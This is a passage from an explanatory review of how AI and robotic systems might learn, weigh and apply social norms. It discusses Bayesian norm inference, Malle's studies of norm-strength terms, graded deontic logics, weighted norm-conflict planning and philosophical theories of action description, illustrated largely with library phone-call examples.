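The learner assumes that the other agents pursue their own rewards and comply with a shared set of norms. Behaviour that self-interest doesn't explain, such as walking past an apple, is therefore evidence of a norm. The learner uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each norm. An action raises that probability if it is more likely with the norm than without it, and the larger the ratio, the larger the increase. To estimate these likelihoods, the learner calculates the value Q of each action to the agent and assumes that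 the agent chooses an action with probability proportional to e^Q.

Some invented numbers illustrate how the method would learn the library's ban on talking on the phone. Talking at the desk is worth 2 to a phone's owner, leaving is worth 1, and breaking a ban would subtract 3.

1. Without a ban, an owner leaves with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e²), or about 0.27.
2. With a ban, talking is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so an owner leaves with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹), or about 0.88.
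3. Each owner who leaves therefore multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.88 / 0.27, or about 3.3.
4. A learner that starts with a 10% belief in the ban reaches 27% after one owner leaves and 98% after five.

If owners prefer the pavement anyway, the same behaviour is much weaker evidence of a ban. Suppose leaving is worth 2 and talking at the desk is worth 0. Owners then leave with probability 0.88 even without a ban, so watching five of them leave raises the learner's belief in a ban only from 10% to 17%. Unlike counting behaviour as endorsement, this method separates a norm from a shared preference, such as taking milk in coffee, but only if the learner knows what people want. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan assume that each agent has a reasonably accurate model of the others, which is easier when everyone wants the same thing, such as apples.

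The main experiment had three experienced agents that followed five norms, and one learner that watched them for 300 steps while acting itself. The learner considered 68 possible norms. These can form 2⁶⁸ sets, about 3 × 10²⁰, so it updated its belief in each norm separately, as if no other norm existed. This avoids the exponential growth in hypotheses in the algorithm of Sarathy and colleagues, but it means that the learner can't discount evidence for one norm when another norm already explains the same behavior.

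Over 13 runs, the learner became at least 95% certain of 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it was this certain of were real. These averages correspond to accepting about 13 norms, of which roughly 4 existed. With more observation, the learner found more of the real norms, but a larger share of the norms it accepted were false. A quarter of the way through, it had found only 25% of the real norms, but 47% of those it accepted were real. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan emphasise how quickly it learned, since learning methods that don't plan with explicit rules had needed millions of steps. The false norms are a serious problem for judging other people's conduct, because the learner would classify agents as breaking rules that nobody has.

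Some of the false norms did little harm because they were near-duplicates of real ones, such as a pollution limit of 40% instead of 30%. Others had no basis. For example, the learner inferred that agents must not move when more than 55% of the river is dirty, because it never observed any agent doing so. But the cleaners kept the river clean enough that this situation rarely arose. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

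### From conduct and speech to demand

None of these methods directly estimates what members of a community demand of each other, which is the second condition in the definition by Malle and colleagues. As a result, they can infer norms that don't exist, such as the false ban on moving near a dirty river. If nobody has ever played the trumpet in a library, it is probably forbidden there, but readers may never have used the top shelf simply because they can't reach it.

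The learner also made the opposite mistake, doubting a norm that was real. One of the five real norms obliged a farmer to pay its cleaner in apples. To do so, the farmer had to run after the cleaner, and often failed. The learner often treated the failure to pay as evidence that no duty existed, so after 300 steps its average belief in this norm was only 0.4. A learner that could distinguish trying from not trying would do better here, since chasing the cleaner with apples suggests that the farmer has a duty to pay.

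Recognising effort doesn't help when people break a norm on purpose. In the phone example, each owner who talks at the desk divides the odds of a ban by about 6, so the probability the learner assigns to a ban falls in the long run if fewer than about 60% of owners leave. If half the owners ignored a ban, that probability would approach zero, even if readers glared at every offender. Yet a ban that half the community follows could well be a norm by Malle and colleagues' definition, though one that nearly everyone breaks is not.

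Speech seems closer to what a group demands, but Olson uses it to estimate what people privately believe. Someone who eats meat may say that eating animals is wrong because the company is vegan, and someone who sincerely believes that shoes are obligatory may go barefoot. Olson therefore discounts what Demarcus yelled while his boss was watching. That is reasonable when estimating his belief, but the yell is also the story's strongest evidence of a demand, because he told someone to put on shoes and was apparently under pressure from his boss to do so. A visitor who trusted the program's conclusion might get into trouble at the coffee shop.

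A whole community can enforce a norm that none of its members believes in. Every reader in a library might privately think that whispering is harmless, but hush anyone who whispers because they assume the others mind. If Olson's program estimated reliability perfectly, it would conclude that the readers consider whispering optional, and a newcomer who relied on this would be hushed.

The three methods would handle typical library cases as follows, if the first counts only conduct as endorsement:

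| Case | Endorsements from conduct | Olson's statements | Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sits by the window for the light | Mistakes it for an obligation, if sitting there counts as endorsing one | Finds no norm, because nobody says one must | Finds little evidence, if it knows that readers like light |
| Half of all owners talk on the phone and readers tell them off | Finds support for a permission | Finds a ban, if it trusts the readers | Finds no ban |
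| Nobody uses the top shelf because nobody can reach it | Has no evidence of a permission | Has no evidence | May find a ban, if it overlooks the height |
| Owners always leave to take calls, and nobody mentions it | Finds no support for talking at the desk | Has no evidence | Finds a ban, if leaving is inconvenient |

The missing evidence is how people react to an action. If library readers hush nine out of ten people who talk on the phone but hardly ever hush people who turn pages, they hold a norm against phone calls, even if many people make them. Sarathy and colleagues mention that a newcomer to a library might learn from frowns, and their format could treat a frown as a source of evidence against a permission, but they tested the format only on questionnaire answers. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose adding sanctions, which would be both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to obey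 it, but their experiments included none.

In one of those experiments, three learners started without norms and came to share a firm belief that several existed. Many of these norms served no purpose, and the agents had no means of enforcing any of them. Each agent complied because it had inferred the rules from the others' behaviour. It is doubtful that these were norms by Malle and colleagues' definition, since no agent demanded anything of the others. Even so, a learner that joined the group would have found good evidence for them.

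Reactions are also limited as evidence. One irritable reader who hushes everyone doesn't show that the community holds a norm, and a norm that people always follow produces no reactions to observe. In that case, the program has to ask people or look at what they give up to comply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply initial probabilities, although these would carry over any cultural bias in the model. The owner's behaviour is informative as well. Whispering "hold on" and walking out takes time and keeps the caller waiting, and an owner who expected nobody to object would have little reason to do either.

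## Strength: how norms come in degrees and how conflicts are weighed

People in a library who hush someone for talking on the phone show that they hold a norm against it, but not how serious they think the offence is. Standard deontic logic does not represent seriousness, but a program needs this information when a person can follow only one of two norms.

### Ranking the words for norms

In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), Malle looked for degrees in the words people use to teach norms. Someone explaining a library to a visitor can call phone talk "frowned upon", "unacceptable" or "forbidden". If these words are rough synonyms, people who have to put them in order should disagree. If speakers share a sense of degree, their orders should match. Malle tested this in four studies with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk:

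1. Participants put 23 terms in order of strength, either terms for prescriptions ("one should") or terms for prohibitions.
2. New participants rated about half as many terms from 1 to 10. There were two sets of terms with some words in common, to check whether a word's rating depended on the words around it.
3. Participants imagined learning the norms of a new community and rated terms from 1 to 11. They also rated seven terms for permission.
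4. Participants ranked eight terms and then rated the same eight.

The average ranks in the first study correlated at 0.98 with the average ratings in the second. Words that appeared in both sets of the second study got almost the same rating in each, with an average difference of 0.09 points.

People also agreed with each other reasonably well. In the first study, the average correlation between one participant's order and the group's was 0.60 for prescriptions and 0.76 for prohibitions. The intraclass correlation, a stricter measure of how well one randomly chosen participant stands in for another, was 0.37 for prescriptions and 0.59 for prohibitions. For comparison, Malle calculated values of 0.46 and 0.51 for earlier studies in which people rated good and bad behaviours. He then excluded the participants whose order ran against the group's, about one in ten. This was bound to raise agreement,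 and the intraclass correlations rose to 0.48 for prescriptions and 0.79 for prohibitions.

From the fourth study, Malle selected five terms on each side. These are their average ratings, from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"):

| Prescriptions | Mean | Prohibitions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 10.30 | Forbidden | 10.58 |
| Expected | 8.87 | Barred | 9.47 |
| Called for | 7.31 | Unacceptable | 7.31 |
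| Encouraged | 6.31 | Objectionable | 5.89 |
| Suggested | 5.36 | Frowned upon | 4.25 |

The value for "frowned upon" may contain a misprint, because the confidence interval printed beside it, 3.94 to 5.08, is not centred on 4.25.

Even words for permission are not quite neutral. On a scale from −1 (slightly discouraged) to 1 (slightly encouraged), "tolerated" averaged −0.25, "discretionary" −0.05 and "permitted" 0.41. A librarian who says phones are "tolerated" is hinting that visitors should leave them in their bags.

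The order of the words is more reliable than their average ratings. "Forbidden" averaged about 9.0 in the third study and 10.58 in the fourth, although both used ratings from 1 to 11. "Called for" and "expected" were indistinguishable in the second study but more than 1.5 points apart in the fourth. Participants in the fourth study had just ranked the words, which may have led them to spread out their ratings.

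The number of levels also depends on the size of the study. Malle chose words whose confidence intervals didn't overlap, and intervals get narrower as more people take part, so a larger study could have separated more than five words.

Malle tested only English speakers, and he names several open questions. Participants rated "encouraged" about one point above "suggested", and "called for" about one point above "encouraged", but these two differences in strength may not be equal. Participants also rated the words without any action attached, so it is unclear whether an "unacceptable" noise in a library is worse than an "objectionable" one once people know what the noises are.

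The strength ratings for prescriptions and prohibitions can't be compared directly, because different participants rated each set and answered different questions. One group rated how strongly a community wants its members to do something, and the other rated how strongly it tries to deter them. The shared mean of 7.31 therefore doesn't show that "called for" and "unacceptable" are equally strong. Likewise, if answering a call is "expected" (8.87) and talking on the phone is "unacceptable" (7.31), the ratings don't show which norm should take priority.

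Malle and colleagues suggest estimating the strength of an actual norm by combining evidence of how many people comply, how forcefully they state the norm, and how severely they respond to violations. Each kind of evidence can be misleading. For example, a librarian who asks, "Would you mind taking that outside?" may be politely enforcing a strict ban.

### What the numbers in formal models measure

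Malle concludes that formal models need either many more deontic operators or a number for strength. The idea that obligations have degrees is much older. Dellunde and Godo, in *Introducing Grades in Deontic Logics* (2008), trace it to the moral philosopher W. D. Ross, who considered how duties can conflict. Several formal models included numbers before Malle's studies, but those numbers measure different things.

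**Priority.** Dellunde and Godo keep standard deontic logic as it is, so every norm is still simply true or false. They add an operator N, which gives each norm a priority between 0 and 1. Only the order of these priorities matters. In their example, a company gives premium customers a discount but refuses it on special orders, and John is a premium customer with a special order. With invented priorities of 0.6 for the discount and 0.9 for the refusal, the logic works as follows:

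1. Both norms apply to John, and together they imply a contradiction.
2. A combination of statements gets the lowest priority among them, so the contradiction gets 0.6.
3. The logic accepts only conclusions with a priority above 0.6.
4. The refusal passes this test and the discount doesn't, so John pays the full price.

This prevents the contradiction from making everything obligatory, but it also removes norms that have nothing to do with the conflict. If the company has a norm with priority 0.4 that staff should greet customers, that norm is removed because its priority is below 0.6. In a library, a conflict over a phone call could remove a weak norm about pushing in one's chair.

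**Probability.** Dellunde and Godo's other operator, P, gives a norm a probability. In their example, a person with a disability chooses between two supermarkets. Each must have an accessible entrance, and nobody may park in the reserved spaces without the right to. The person picks the supermarket with the higher value of P(O(accessible and spaces free)).

Dellunde and Godo define this value as the probability that the obligation holds, although they interpret it as the probability that people comply with the norms. A supermarket with only stairs could still, with certainty, be obliged to have an accessible entrance. The language can't express the probability of compliance, because it allows P only in front of statements about what is obligatory, not in front of plain facts such as "the entrance is accessible". The value is therefore closer to certainty than to prevalence, and it doesn't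 measure strength.

**Resistance to contrary behaviour.** In *Towards a Logic of Graded Normativity and Norm Adherence*, Nickles (2007) represents norms as expectations about behaviour. He considers open systems, where nobody can guarantee that agents will follow norms because they may be insincere and can leave at any time. An adaptive expectation is a prediction, while a normative one prescribes what agents should do. His "soft norms" lie between the two and weaken to some degree when behaviour contradicts them.

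Suppose a librarian expects people to take calls outside, and ten people in a row take calls at their desks. She should drop her expectation if it is a prediction, but if it is a norm, she can keep it and regard all ten as offenders. As Dellunde and Godo describe the approach, the degree to which an expectation is normative depends on how well it resists change in such cases over time. This approach suits norms in decline. But resistance to change isn't quite the same as strength, since a community could keep a mild courtesy for centuries.

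**Salience.** Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, study how agents come to follow norms without outside enforcement. Malle reports that the norms in their systems vary in prevalence and in salience, which is how prominent an agent thinks a norm is in the group. A ban on phones is salient in a library with a sign on every wall. The ban on burning the books is much stronger, but it may have little salience because nobody has reason to mention it.

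**Weak and strong necessity.** Linguists who build on Angelika Kratzer's work explain the difference between "must" and "ought" without numbers. They rank the relevant possible worlds from best to worst, in an order that depends on the context. "The owner must leave" is true if the owner leaves in all the best worlds. A common proposal for "ought" adds a second ranking of only those best worlds. "The owner ought to leave" is true if the owner leaves in all the worlds that come out best in the second ranking. Linguists call "must" strong necessity and "ought" weak necessity.

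Suppose the library's rules supply the first ranking and courtesy to the caller supplies the second. The rules exclude the worlds where the phone's owner talks at the desk. In all the remaining worlds the owner takes the call outside, so the owner must go outside. In only some of them does the owner whisper "hold on" first. Courtesy favours those worlds, so the owner ought to whisper but doesn't have to. Standard deontic logic turned "You can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend" into a contradiction, and the second ranking avoids this. The two rankings provide only two grades, though, while Malle's participants distinguished at least four or five.

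| Model | What it measures | Why this can differ from strength |
|---|---|---|
| Dellunde and Godo, N | Which norm wins a conflict | A rule can win because of who issued it |
| Dellunde and Godo, P | How likely it is that an obligation holds | A weak norm can certainly exist |
| Nickles | How well an expectation survives contrary behaviour | A mild courtesy can last for centuries |
| Andrighetto and colleagues | How prominent a norm is in a group | People rarely mention some of the strongest bans |
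| "Must" and "ought" | Whether a norm belongs to the first or second ranking | There are only two grades |

Strength also matters after a violation, when a robot has to decide how harshly to respond. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation Response*, propose a simple formula that measures the benefit of a rebuke by how much it corrects each observer's view of the violation's severity, with the offender included as an observer. For example, if the true severity is 6 but an observer thinks it is 2, a rebuke that suggests 5 shrinks the observer's error from 4 to 1, a benefit of 3. The robot then subtracts the offender's embarrassment in front of each observer.

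Wen and Williams call the model naive. In it, if everyone present already knows how severe the violation is, a rebuke has no benefit and only causes embarrassment. Oddly, a robot using the formula would therefore correct a visitor who didn't know about the phone ban, but not a regular who ignores it.

### One number from forbidden to required

Malle and colleagues propose replacing the three deontic operators with a single one that takes a value from 0 to 1. An action is prohibited at 0, permitted in the sense of "optional" at 0.5, and prescribed at 1. Values in between can represent grades such as "suggested" and "frowned upon".

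A program could estimate the value by averaging what members of the community think, but this goes wrong when they disagree. Suppose a hospital library is used by 50 surgeons, who require each other to answer calls at once, even at a desk, and 50 students, who forbid it. The average is (50 × 1 + 50 × 0) / 100 = 0.5, so the program reports that answering at a desk is permitted.

In another library, all 100 users regard answering a call as optional, and the average is also 0.5. Nobody there will object if a newcomer answers one. In the hospital library, no user regards it as optional, and half will object whatever the newcomer does.

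The proposal to represent prevalence as a confidence interval doesn't solve this problem. With 100 people, the 95% interval for the hospital library is about 0.40 to 0.60. With 10,000 people divided in the same way, it is 0.49 to 0.51. As the program collects more evidence, the interval narrows around a verdict that none of the users hold.

A second number measuring the spread of people's views would help. The standard deviation is 0.5 in the hospital library and 0 in the indifferent one, and it doesn't shrink as more people answer. But intermediate values are ambiguous. If a quarter of a community forbids an action, half regards it as optional and a quarter requires it, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. A community with half its members at 0.15 and half at 0.85 has the same average and about the same standard deviation, although nobody in it is neutral.

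Storing the share of people at each level would be more informative. For the hospital library, the record would be 50% "forbidden", 0% "optional" and 50% "required". If the program also records who holds which view, it can treat surgeons and students as two communities, each with a clear norm, and give two verdicts instead of an average.

A value of 0.5 can also arise in two other ways. A program with no evidence might start at 0.5, whereas a belief interval from 0 to 1 would show that it has no evidence. Or a single user may believe both that surgeons must answer and that talking at a desk is forbidden. If the program combines these two norms into one value, it loses the record of the conflict and can't explain why a surgeon who rightly answers should still apologise to the readers.

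### Choosing which norm to break

When neither of two conflicting norms is more specific than the other, as when a hospital calls someone in a library, a program has to compare their strength. Malle and colleagues recommend that the agent then minimise the cost of the violations, and they cite a method from Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2018).

Kasenberg and Scheutz use a Markov decision process, which lists the states of a small world, the actions available in each state, and the probability of every possible next state. A norm is a pair (w, φ). The weight w is a positive number that shows how important the norm is, and φ is a formula in temporal logic, such as "the rooms are always clean". The agent chooses its actions roughly as follows:

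1. At every time step, it picks an action and decides for each norm whether to keep or suspend it.
2. Suspending a norm costs w for that step.
3. A cost that arises t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ. Here γ is 0.99, so later violations count slightly less.
4. The agent adds up the costs of all norms over time and chooses the plan with the lowest expected total.

A norm that the agent suspends forever therefore costs w × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …), or 100w.

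The test case is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. The norms are to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to talk to people while they are speaking (5), not to get damaged (200) and not to let a person get injured (40,000). Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the weights by hand and ran four scenarios:

- **Ordinary cleaning.** The person keeps making messes and the battery runs down, so the rooms can't always be clean. The robot suspends its duty now and then to recharge, because an empty battery would mean suspending it forever.
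- **A puddle.** Vacuuming it would damage the robot, which costs 200. Waiting three steps for it to dry costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 2.97, so the robot waits.
- **Broken glass.** The person enters the room with a probability of 0.125 at each step. Leaving the glass for just one step costs at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The robot vacuums it up and accepts the damage, for 200.
- **Broken glass and a phone call.** The robot can now warn the person, who is on the phone in the other room and will still be talking when it arrives with a probability of 0.8. The interruption costs 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and leaving the glass on the floor forever costs 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

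The last result depends heavily on γ. If γ is 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty is 200 for leaving the glass forever and 3.98 for the interruption. The total, 203.98, then exceeds the penalty for the damage, so the robot should vacuum up the glass, even though the norms and weights are the same. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether later violations should count less.

The same method applies to the library. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each step lasts ten seconds and later penalties count as much as immediate ones. The ban on phone talk has a weight of 10 and the norm of being quiet a weight of 1. Missing the call carries a one-time penalty of 8. Walking out takes three steps, and a caller who hears only ringing has a 0.5 probability of hanging up in that time.

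| What the owner does | Phone talk | Noise | Missed call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks at the desk for three minutes | 180 | 18 | 0 | 198 |
| Switches the phone off | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Walks out while it rings and answers outside | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Whispers "hold on" and walks out | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, if the whisper counts as phone talk | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

Whispering is the best option if it doesn't count as phone talk. If it does, the owner should walk out while the phone rings. The right choice depends on what "phone talk" means, which the weights don't determine.

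The step length also affects the result. If each step lasted two seconds and the weights stayed the same, the penalty for the three-minute conversation would be five times as large, while the penalty for missing the call would still be 8. Malle's ratings have no unit of time, so a programmer using them as weights would first have to decide what period each rating covers.

Even with good weights, the method finds the best action but doesn't judge whether the others are permissible or forbidden. Walking out while the phone rings has a penalty of 7, which is worse than 1, but few readers would call it forbidden. A program that judges other people's actions also needs a rule for how much worse than the best option a permissible action can be. Kasenberg and Scheutz's system doesn't need this rule because it is a planner.

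The method also slows down as norms are added, because each norm doubles the number of combinations of "keep" and "suspend". With 20 norms, there are more than a million combinations for each action. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest first working out which norms are likely to be relevant, which is the purpose of norm activation.

A system can also learn weights from behaviour instead of having them set by hand. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018) lists conflicts between norms among the challenges for such learning. In principle, conflicts are also informative, because people's choices put limits on the weights. In the library example, let the penalty for missing the call be m instead of 8. An owner who walks out while the phone rings, instead of switching it off, accepts a penalty of 3 + 0.5m to avoid a penalty of m. This choice makes sense only if m is more than 6. But m may partly reflect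 the owner's wish to take the call.

### Whether many weak norms can outweigh a strong one

If an agent adds up weights, enough weak norms will always outweigh a strong one. Suppose the vacuum robot had a separate cleaning norm for each room of a large building, each with a weight of 1. Leaving 401 rooms dirty forever would carry a total penalty of 401 × 100 = 40,100. Letting someone get injured once would carry a penalty of 40,000, so the robot would allow the injury if that was the only way to avoid leaving the rooms dirty.

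The result also depends on how the designer divides up the norms. If a single norm requires all rooms to be clean, the same 401 dirty rooms carry a penalty of only 100. In the library, a loud call might violate "be quiet", "don't disturb others" and "be considerate". Adding all three violations would count the same disturbance three times.

Adding weights also requires more information than Malle's scale provides. If his ratings were the weights, two "objectionable" actions would total 11.78, making them worse than one "forbidden" action at 10.58. But if only the order of the words is known, 10 to the power of each rating would be an equally good set of weights, because it keeps the ten words in the same order. Two objectionable actions would then total about 1.6 million and one forbidden action about 38 billion, making the forbidden action worse.

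Under a lexicographic order, which Kasenberg and Scheutz mention as an alternative, the agent first does as well as it can on the strongest norm and considers weaker norms only to break ties. Because nothing is added across levels, no number of dirty rooms could justify an injury. The method requires only the order of the norms.

Its weakness is that it can give a tiny risk too much importance. If cleaning carried a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, the robot would never clean, however dirty the rooms became. With weights, that risk adds a penalty of 0.04, and the robot would still clean. The problem is less serious for norms that forbid an action instead of an outcome, since people usually know what they are doing, such as whether they are talking on the phone in a reading room.

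It seems better to combine the two methods by grouping norms into a few levels and adding weights only within each level. Kasenberg and Scheutz outline a version of this for conflicting obligations, although their robot uses weights alone. The semantics of "must" and "ought" also has this structure, with two levels, because courtesy to the caller can never justify breaking the library's rules.

In the library example, a reader then couldn't justify a long call at the desk by listing the many small courtesies it allows. A call from a hospital could be justified, but only if the duty to answer it belongs to the same level as the ban or a higher one. Someone still has to decide where the levels begin and end, because Malle's ratings show no obvious gaps. None of these studies tested whether people judge several violations of weak norms to be worse than one violation of a strong norm.

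## Why one act falls under many descriptions

Comparing the strength of norms does not settle whether the whispered "hold on" breaks the ban on phone talk. The ban forbids "talking on the phone". What happens in the reading room is a movement of the owner's lips, a faint sound and a purpose, which is to keep the caller on the line until the owner is outside. Several phrases fit these facts, and they invite different verdicts:

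| True description of the whisper | Verdict it invites |
|---|---|
| Moving one's lips | Permissible, because no norm mentions it |
| Whispering briefly in a library | Permissible, because a norm permits it |
| Asking a caller to wait | Permissible, and polite |
| Answering a call | Obligatory, or at least expected |
| Talking on the phone in a library | Forbidden |
| Disturbing the person at the next table | Forbidden, or frowned upon |

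Suppose one witness reports that the owner answered a call and another reports that the owner talked on the phone. Both reports are correct, but a program could reach opposite verdicts from them.

### One event or several acts

Philosophers studied this problem long before anyone built a normative multi-agent system. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who pumps poisoned water into a house's supply to poison the people who live there. He moves his arm, operates the pump, replenishes the supply and poisons the inhabitants. Anscombe held that these are four descriptions of one action.

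The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how asking "Why?" puts such descriptions in order. The man is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water because he is replenishing the house's supply. Likewise, the owner of the phone is moving their lips because they are asking the caller to wait, and they are doing that because they want to take the call outside. "Disturbing the person at the next table" is also true, but it doesn't belong in this series because the owner isn't whispering for that purpose.

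Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, has a domestic example in an essay from 1963. He flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler to the fact that he is home. Davidson counts one action here, again with four descriptions, and warns against an argument that this seems to allow:

1. His reason for flipping the switch was that he wanted to turn on the light.
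2. Flipping the switch was the same event as alerting the prowler.
3. Therefore, his reason for alerting the prowler was that he wanted to turn on the light.

The conclusion is false, since he had no reason to alert a prowler he didn't know about. Davidson accepts both premises but rejects the inference, because he thinks a reason explains an action only under a particular description.

Alvin Goldman, in a theory of action he published in 1970, rejected the second premise instead. For him, an act is an agent's having a certain property at a certain time. Flipping a switch and alerting a prowler are different properties, so they are different acts, linked by the word "by": Davidson alerts the prowler by turning on the light, and turns on the light by flipping the switch. Goldman called this link "generation" and distinguished several kinds:

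- **Causal.** The owner disturbs a neighbour by whispering, because the whisper causes the disturbance.
- **Conventional.** A driver signals a turn by raising an arm, because a convention gives the gesture this meaning.
- **Simple.** The owner talks on the phone by whispering, because a call happens to be open.
- **Augmentation.** The owner whispers, and does so briefly. The longer description only adds a detail.

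One argument for Goldman is that "by" works in only one direction. The owner disturbs the neighbour by whispering but does not whisper by disturbing the neighbour, and if these were the same act, the two should be interchangeable. A defender of Davidson can reply that "by", like "reason for", depends on how a speaker describes the event. Goldman's view also implies a very large number of acts. Whispering, whispering in a library and whispering in a library on a Tuesday would be three acts within the same two seconds.

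Davidson's view makes it hard to say when an act happened. If someone kills a man by poisoning him, the killing seems to be the same event as the poisoning, yet the victim may die much later. Davidson asks whether Odysseus slew Antinous when he shot the arrow or when Antinous died. He proposed an answer in one essay and abandoned it in a later one. A similar question arises for a norm system about where an act happened. Suppose someone standing on the pavement disturbs the readers in a library by calling a phone in the reading room. The program has to decide whether the act happened in the library, where the norm about noise applies, or outside.

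A program can use Goldman's kinds of generation without settling how many acts there are. They are useful because each link between descriptions requires different knowledge. The program needs to know how sound affects people nearby to get from "whispering" to "disturbing a neighbour". To get to "talking on the phone" instead, it needs to know whether a call is open and how the library uses the word "talking".

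### Why a norm cannot attach to the event itself

Suppose that a program follows Davidson in counting one event, calls it e, and attaches its verdicts directly to e:

1. e is a brief whisper, and brief whispers are permitted, so e is permitted.
2. e is also talking on the phone, which is forbidden, so e is forbidden.
3. Nothing is both permitted and forbidden, so the program contradicts itself.

This is similar to the mistake in the argument about the prowler. Each norm is about a kind of action, but the program treats it as an unqualified verdict on one event that belongs to several kinds. The permission and the ban are compatible as general rules, since a reader can whisper to a neighbour without using a phone, and can break the ban by talking loudly on one. They conflict only over conduct that falls under both.

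Norms also have to attach to kinds of action because people use them to guide actions that nobody has performed yet, so there is often no event for the norm to refer to. Davidson makes a similar point about wanting to turn on the light. His want is not for a particular event, because any of an indefinitely large number of actions would satisfy it. A ban on phone talk likewise covers indefinitely many possible calls rather than a particular one.

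Goldman's view avoids the contradiction because whispering and talking on the phone are two acts, each with its own verdict. But this doesn't much help an owner who asks "May I do this?", since in this scene they cannot perform one act without the other. On both views, the program can list a verdict for each description, but it needs a rule for combining the verdicts into one answer.

### Any true description, or only the relevant one

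A strict rule would forbid an act if at least one true description of it is forbidden. This prevents people from escaping a norm by redescribing what they do. A man who shoots someone also bends his finger, which no norm forbids, but the rule still forbids his act because it is a shooting. A corresponding rule for permissions would be absurd, since it would permit the shooting because bending a finger is permitted. A prohibition under one description therefore has to override a permission under another.

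That priority causes a problem in the library example. If "talking on the phone" is a true description of the whisper, the whisper is forbidden, even though another norm permits brief whispers. A prohibition would override any other exception stated as a permission in the same way. The father in Malle's example, who hurts his daughter while removing sea urchin spines from her foot, would be doing something forbidden, and so would every surgeon who cuts a patient.

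The rule also makes some verdicts depend on what happens after the act. Suppose the whisper startles a reader, who spills coffee on a rare book. "Causing damage to a book" then becomes a true description of what the owner did, so an act that was permissible when the owner considered it turns out to have been forbidden. Nobody could have made that judgment in time, so it is useless as guidance.

An agent's ignorance is not always an objection to calling his action forbidden. *Anscombe's Intention*, from God and the Good Life, describes someone who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is Smith's. If a norm forbids sawing up other people's property, it seems right to call the action forbidden and to consider his ignorance when deciding whether to blame him. The spilled coffee is different because checking beforehand could not have revealed that it would spill.

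A more lenient rule counts only the relevant description of an act. It treats the father as removing a spine and the owner as whispering briefly, so it permits both actions. These verdicts seem right, but the rule is incomplete until someone specifies what makes a description relevant, and there are several possible criteria.

A rule that judged an act by the description under which the agent acts intentionally would let people ignore whatever harm they foresee but don't aim at. Someone talking loudly at a desk may intend only to close a sale. If Anscombe's man had known about the poison but pumped only for his wages, he could say that he was just replenishing the supply.

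Another option is to include every description that the agent knew, or should have known, to be true. God and the Good Life suggests asking about this when deciding whether to hold someone responsible. This rule covers the hired man at the pump but not the spilled coffee. However, the father knew that he was hurting his daughter, and the owner knew that a call was open, so the rule still includes the descriptions that caused trouble in those cases.

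The relevant description could also be the one that stands out to an observer. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral judgment as categorization (MJAC)*, argue that people judge actions by sorting them into categories such as "morally wrong", with the same abilities they use to sort objects. They cite an experiment in which people were quicker to confirm that a basketball floats after reading that someone used one when a boat sank than after reading that one was worn from use. The context changed which of the ball's properties was relevant. In a library, the crossed-out phone on the wall may similarly make "talking on the phone" stand out.

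People may often select a description this way, but that does not show that they select well. A speaker can make a description stand out just by using it. McHugh and colleagues contrast a "massacre of innocent civilians" with "collateral damage". A system that accepted the last phrase it read would be easy to manipulate.

The most promising candidate for the library is the norm's purpose. If the ban on phone talk exists to protect readers' concentration, it should prevent a ten-minute call, but probably not two whispered words. To apply this test, a program would need a record of each norm's purpose, and ν-BDI, T-Norm and norm frames have no field for it. People also disagree about purposes. A librarian might say that the ban exists so that staff don't have to argue about how quiet a call was, in which case the whisper violates it too.

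A judge can misuse any of these definitions by first deciding that the whisper is fine and then calling it "whispering" for that reason. Relevance then has no effect on the verdict. To prevent this, the judge has to use the definition to select a description before anyone knows which verdict will follow.

It may be better for a program to consider several descriptions of an act than to pick one. The program could collect every description that an activated norm mentions, leave out those that depend on consequences nobody could foresee, and treat any remaining disagreement as a conflict between norms. In the father's case, it would weigh a ban on hurting children against a duty to remove the spine. It would still need exceptions and strengths for the norms to reach a verdict, but it could choose between them explicitly instead of letting its description of the act decide.

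### Mikhail's trees of action

People judging a moral dilemma seem to organise the different descriptions of an act without effort, and the legal scholar John Mikhail has tried to work out how. In *Any Animal Whatever*, he examined 25 short stories from Joshua Greene's brain-imaging research. The stories increased activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and Greene had concluded from this that emotion drives people's objections to the actions in them. Mikhail replies that all the actions are well-known crimes or torts (wrongs for which a victim can sue). By his count, 22 of the 25 fit purposeful battery, intentional homicide or both, two are cases of rape and sexual battery, and one is a case of negligence.

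People could therefore be applying a rule against battery, roughly touching someone without consent, rather than just reacting to something upsetting. The count does not prove this, because a lawyer classified the stories and ordinary readers may classify them differently. Somebody could also both recognise a battery and be upset by it.

In Mikhail's broader theory, people convert a story into a structural description before they judge it. The conversion has roughly five steps:

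1. **Time.** They put the events in order.
2. **Cause.** They break verbs into causes and effects, so that "she killed him" becomes "she did something that caused his death".
3. **Good and bad.** They identify which effects are good or bad for someone.
4. **Intention.** They work out which effects are the agent's goal, which are means to it, and which are side effects.
5. **Norms.** They check whether the result contains a forbidden act, such as battery.

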